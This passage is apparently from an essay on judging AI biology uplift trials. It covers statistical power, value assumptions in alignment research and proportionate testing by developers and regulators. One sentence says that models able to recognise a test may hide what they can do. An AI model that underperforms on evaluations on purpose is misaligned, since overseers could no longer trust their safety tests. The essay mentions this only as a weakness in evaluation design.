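A developer worried only about a threefold rise could reasonably do without safeguards. One that worries about a doubling, and considers a missed danger 19 times as bad as a false alarm, should apply them, because that ratio justifies safeguards once the probability of a doubling exceeds 5%. Both could accept every figure in the table and agree with Hong and colleagues that the trial found no significant difference. Publishing such a table would also partly meet Betz's ideal, since readers could apply their own standard.

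The verdict also depends on whether people measure uplift as a ratio or in percentage points. At the top of the interval for the core sequence, the models would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 15.5%. That rise of about nine points would not reach the ten-point bar in the earlier example of a developer that moved its threshold, but it would more than double the expected number of successes among a given number of attackers.

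In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that uplift studies should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend deciding the smallest effect that would matter for safety and recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If a study finds nothing significant, the researchers should test whether the effect lies within limits they set in advance, and not treat the lack of a significant difference as evidence of safety.

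Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold rise as an example of an effect that matters. By a standard approximation, a trial with the same completion rate as the one by Hong and colleagues would need about 44 people per group to detect a fivefold rise, but about 440 to detect a doubling. Hong and colleagues could therefore rule out a fivefold effect but not a twofold one. A fivefold standard may suit a study with a small budget, but a fourfold rise in successful attacks could still be a disaster. The number of people to recruit therefore depends on how large an increase in harm the researchers are prepared to miss.

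The trial also measured something slightly different from what a developer needs to know. It estimated the effect on an average novice, and 40% of those with the models never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A determined attacker might learn to use the models better, but would also have to obtain the laboratory and materials that the trial supplied. In reflections published by METR (2026), one of the trial's authors writes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect of AI outside the laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

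### A verdict on models that are already out of date

Developers had to choose their precautions in 2025 on the evidence they had at the time, so the trial does not show that those precautions were unnecessary. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of trial participants with the models would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without. Someone who shared that forecast had good reason to want safeguards, even though it turned out to be wrong.

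Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4, and by then the companies had newer models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans later analysed the participants' conversations with the models. Their analysis, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice and that 2026 models were more accurate. If bad advice was part of what held the novices back, newer models may help them more.

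*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that AI substantially helps novices with biology problems they can solve at a computer, without handling equipment. The laboratory trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not have a very large effect on novices, but weak evidence about Mythos 5.1. Anthropic judged in September 2026 that this model could significantly help novices.

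### Objectivity through criticism

The philosopher Helen Longino argues that science can be objective even though scientists have values. Scientists need background assumptions to decide which hypothesis the data support. Some of these assumptions reflect their values, and a group whose members all share an assumption is unlikely to notice it. On her account, as Dung summarises it, objectivity depends on whether the scientific community is organised to support critical reflection, rather than on individual scientists' decisions.

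Longino sets four conditions for such a community. It needs recognised places to publish criticism, and its members have to respond to that criticism and sometimes change their minds. It also needs public standards that critics can appeal to, and reasonably equal intellectual authority, so that a view doesn't prevail just because its supporters have more money or power. Diversity matters because people with different assumptions are more likely to notice each other's mistakes.

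The biology trial shows how this can work. Hong and colleagues reported that models often gave wrong advice about assembling DNA, but they also suggested that novices lacked hands-on skills that are hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Rodriguez and colleagues then re-examined the conversations and gave more weight to the models' mistakes. That weighting affects how much help people should expect from better models, which can correct bad advice more easily than they can teach someone to handle cells.

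A developer could meet some of Longino's conditions internally, as Anthropic does when employees criticise drafts of its risk reports. But these critics work for the company they criticise, and the company can change the standards they appeal to. The staff may also share assumptions that an outsider would question, such as the belief that the world is safer if their company stays at the frontier.

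Her conditions concern sound inquiry, not the authority to make decisions. If a diverse community agreed on how much risk a model adds, that would be a good reason to believe the estimate, but somebody else would still have to decide whether to accept the risk.

### Dung's criticism of alignment research

Dung thinks that some sciences depend on values more than others, and that alignment research is an extreme case. Its results are uncertain, they influence decisions with serious consequences, and many of its central claims are mixed claims. Suppose a company trains a model to give answers that users rate as helpful. If long, careful answers are more helpful than users think, the model may be less helpful than its ratings suggest. Whether the training worked then depends on what people ought to count as help.

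He argues that the field manages these values badly. Researchers seldom state them and have no systematic method for choosing them, although they have many careful methods for testing empirical claims. A paper may therefore present its authors' view of what a model ought to do as a scientific result. Handling values poorly can also create false confidence, for example if researchers demand too little evidence before they call a model aligned.

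Dung asks researchers to identify the value assumptions that matter most to a result and are most open to dispute, and to examine how the result would change under different assumptions. He also asks them to defend their assumptions as rigorously as their technical work and to invite criticism from ethicists and citizens' panels. When an important assumption is hard to settle, they can state the result as conditional on it, though he doesn't expect them to do this for every assumption.

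Dung also worries that a few profit-seeking companies carry out much of the leading alignment research. They could use it to improve their image while avoiding safety measures that hurt their business. They could also distort the field, as tobacco companies did when they funded selected scientists who denied that smoking causes cancer. Dung still wants the companies to do alignment research, since they might otherwise spend the money on making models more capable. He proposes more public funding, which would bring in people with different interests and values.

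These proposals fit well with Longino's account, but money alone will not give a university access to an unreleased model. A public research programme would also need a right to examine such models. Otherwise, its researchers could study only the ones companies chose to share.

### Personal values and decisions that bind others

Dung thinks public opinion should inform and modestly constrain researchers, but that they need not always defer to it. Many people enter alignment research because they fear that AI could destroy humanity, and he thinks a liberal society should leave private citizens some room to try to improve the world, even when most people disagree with them. It is therefore plausibly legitimate, "within some bounds", for researchers to work from their own unusual values.

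This is reasonable for someone who studies a danger that others consider remote. She uses her own time or a willing funder's money, and anyone who disagrees can ignore her paper or write another. Her values may even help the community if they lead her to investigate something nobody else has thought worth studying.

The permission is much weaker for a developer deciding whether to release a model, because people who have never used its products can't avoid the risk by choosing a more cautious company. Dung's argument depends on people's freedom to pursue their own projects, which doesn't normally include exposing others to serious danger without their consent.

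A developer is more justified in following its own values when they make it more cautious than the public would require. If Anthropic blocks too many biology questions, a scientist may be able to use another model, but the victim of an attack has no such option. Extra caution can still harm patients, though, and if every leading company blocked the same research, scientists would have no alternative either.

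Researchers can lose this freedom too. A scientist who wanted to test the models by asking novices to make a dangerous virus would put the whole city at risk, even if her motives were sincere. Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus and obtained approval from an ethics board and a biosafety committee. The power to endanger other people therefore limits the use of personal values, and a developer usually has much more of that power than a researcher.

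### The two settings compared

The table compares a typical group of outside researchers with a developer deciding about its own model.

| | Research community | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears an error | People affected once somebody acts on the finding | Users and outsiders, from the moment of release |
| Whether judgement can wait | Usually | Only if the model or the risky ability waits too |
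| Access to evidence | Published work and whatever companies share | Unreleased models, user records and confidential tests |
| Replication | Possible, but slow and expensive | Rare without the company's help |
| Plurality of views | Many organisations, some with close ties | Staff and the reviewers the company admits |
| Conflict of interest | Funding, access and careers | Revenue, share price and competition |
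| Power to act on the verdict | Indirect | Direct |

A research error can be as deadly as a developer's if a government relies on it, but other people can usually examine a published finding before anyone acts on it. If a developer misjudges a model and releases it, attackers can start using it the same day.

Researchers can leave a question open. The trial team's own summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, concludes with some confidence that the models did not have a large effect, but adds that pinpointing the effect would take a larger sample. A developer could reach the same conclusion but would still have to decide what to do with the model in the meantime. If it leaves the model on sale without safeguards, it has in practice decided that the risk is acceptable.

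A developer has little time to run a trial like this one. According to METR, companies usually have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release. The biology trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models appeared during its eight weeks of laboratory work alone. The trial's author therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year and using faster tests for individual models in between.

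The proposal covers only releases that a developer can reverse. If a trial finds a danger, the developer can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Even for reversible releases, the evidence may be old. Hong and colleagues published six months after their last laboratory session. With the same delay and a new trial every six months, the latest published result would always come from laboratory work that ended six to twelve months earlier.

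Replication has a similar problem. If researchers repeated the trial with 2026 models and found a threefold effect, the models might have improved or the first result might have been a fluke. They could tell which by giving a third group one of the original models, if the company still offered it. According to the METR post, adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place.

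### Researchers who depend on developers

The contrast is less sharp in practice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the biology trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped with the trial's design or operations. The researchers declare no competing interests and report that funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct.

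There is no sign that the companies influenced the result. An independent statistician assigned people to groups, and the scientists who assessed the samples did not know who had used a model. But these protections don't cover every choice, such as how hard to make the tasks. If almost everyone fails, even a helpful model will seem to make little difference. The bisphenol A studies that used insensitive rats had a similar problem. Unlike the investigators in those studies, Hong and colleagues openly discuss how the difficulty of the tasks weakened their trial.

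The critics are not entirely separate either. Two of the four people who wrote the later analysis had helped with the original paper, according to its acknowledgements. Nelly Mak commented on the manuscript, and Jon Sanders helped with the study. This is normal in a small field, and they still found something new. But several papers from such a group may represent fewer independent views than there are organisations behind them.

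Government bodies, companies and academics also write some documents together. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), for example, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It calls for uplift studies together with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, but describes the contributors' agreement as scientific, not as policy. That distinction is useful because a company that helped write the document could otherwise cite it as approval for the company's own thresholds.

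METR works in both settings. One of its staff helped lead the biology trial, which anyone can examine, and its reviewers assess Anthropic's risk reports, where the company can redact the evidence. The public can therefore check METR's work on the trial much better than its work on the risk reports. Access to the evidence and control over publication matter more here than whether a researcher calls herself independent.

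### Matching the effort to the risk

A developer that has to act quickly also needs a way to decide how much testing is enough. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies a principle of European Union law to this question. The paper is mainly about which tests a regulator may require of a company. Under this principle, a required test must be suitable, necessary and balanced.

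A test is suitable if it gives enough information about the risk. It should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful changes in ability, concern the danger in question and follow good scientific practice. The biology trial was realistic, since people worked with real cells and equipment, but it was less able to detect changes because so few of them finished. A multiple-choice exam on which every new model scores 98% would neither resemble real conditions nor detect changes in ability.

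A test is necessary if no less burdensome test would work at least as well. It is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh what people would learn from it. The burden includes money, time and interference with the company's business. Mougan and colleagues would also consider the company's size and how far it created its own constraints. If a company leaves two weeks for safety tests, its complaint that a longer trial would delay its launch should carry little weight.

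They suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to harder ones if the results are unclear or worrying. In their cyber example, the first test points the model to the parts of a program that contain a flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, while success would justify a more realistic test. This approach is weaker for models that can recognise a test, because they may hide what they can do. Bengio and colleagues make it a research priority to develop tests that still work on such models.

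Suppose regulators have 100 models to examine, five of which are dangerous, and a full trial costs $1.9 million, as the biology trial did. If a cheap first test clears 80 of the harmless models and one of the dangerous ones, only 19 models need a full trial. This saves about $154 million, less the cost of the first test, but misses one dangerous model. Nobody can decide from these figures alone whether the saving justifies missing that model. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the right balance takes a "scientifically grounded normative judgment".

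The same reasoning can justify an expensive trial in terms of the developer's own interests. If safeguards that may be unnecessary cost a company $20 million a year, and a trial has a one-in-four chance of showing that it can safely remove them, the expected saving is $5 million for each year the model remains in use. But if the company replaces the model before the trial ends, the trial saves nothing unless its result also applies to the replacement.

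Who strikes the balance also matters. European regulators have some discretion in complex cases, but courts can review their decisions. A developer that used the same three conditions to limit its own testing would be weighing its own costs against other people's safety. It might sincerely conclude that a trial was too burdensome, and an outsider who disagreed could not challenge that in court.

### What a developer can borrow from science

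Some research standards apply inside a company with little change. A developer can define significant uplift in advance and disclose its value assumptions. It can also report the uncertainty of a result along with the verdict, and test whether an effect is small enough to accept, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. None of this requires publishing dangerous details about weapons.

Blinding would help as well. After the laboratory work had ended, Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original amount. They explained that participants had received too little material to reach the original amount reliably. They did not yet know who had used the models, so they could not have chosen the change to favour either group. A developer could have specialists grade a mixture of work from people who used the new model, an older one or no model, and settle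 any change to the scoring before revealing which was which.

Other protections depend on features of a research community that a company lacks. A developer often can't wait for several groups to repeat a test, but it can apply provisional safeguards and set a date for reviewing them. METR's post recommends developing safeguards before trials show an urgent need for them, partly because early use gives a company time to reduce false alarms. Fewer false alarms would make it less disruptive to act on weak evidence, and the review date would keep a temporary restriction from becoming permanent by default.

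External review can partly replace open criticism. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes hold confidential study plans and arrange an independent review of the methods before anyone collects data. An institute should choose reviewers from different fields, including people who don't depend on developers for money or access, to provide some of the diversity that Longino values.

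A reviewer in this position also needs more power than a scientific critic usually has. Other researchers can reject a scientist's paper if she ignores a good criticism, but a developer can ignore one and release its model anyway. A regulator could require the developer to keep its existing safeguards in place until it has answered the reviewer's main objections in writing, and could decide the matter itself if the developer and reviewer still disagree.
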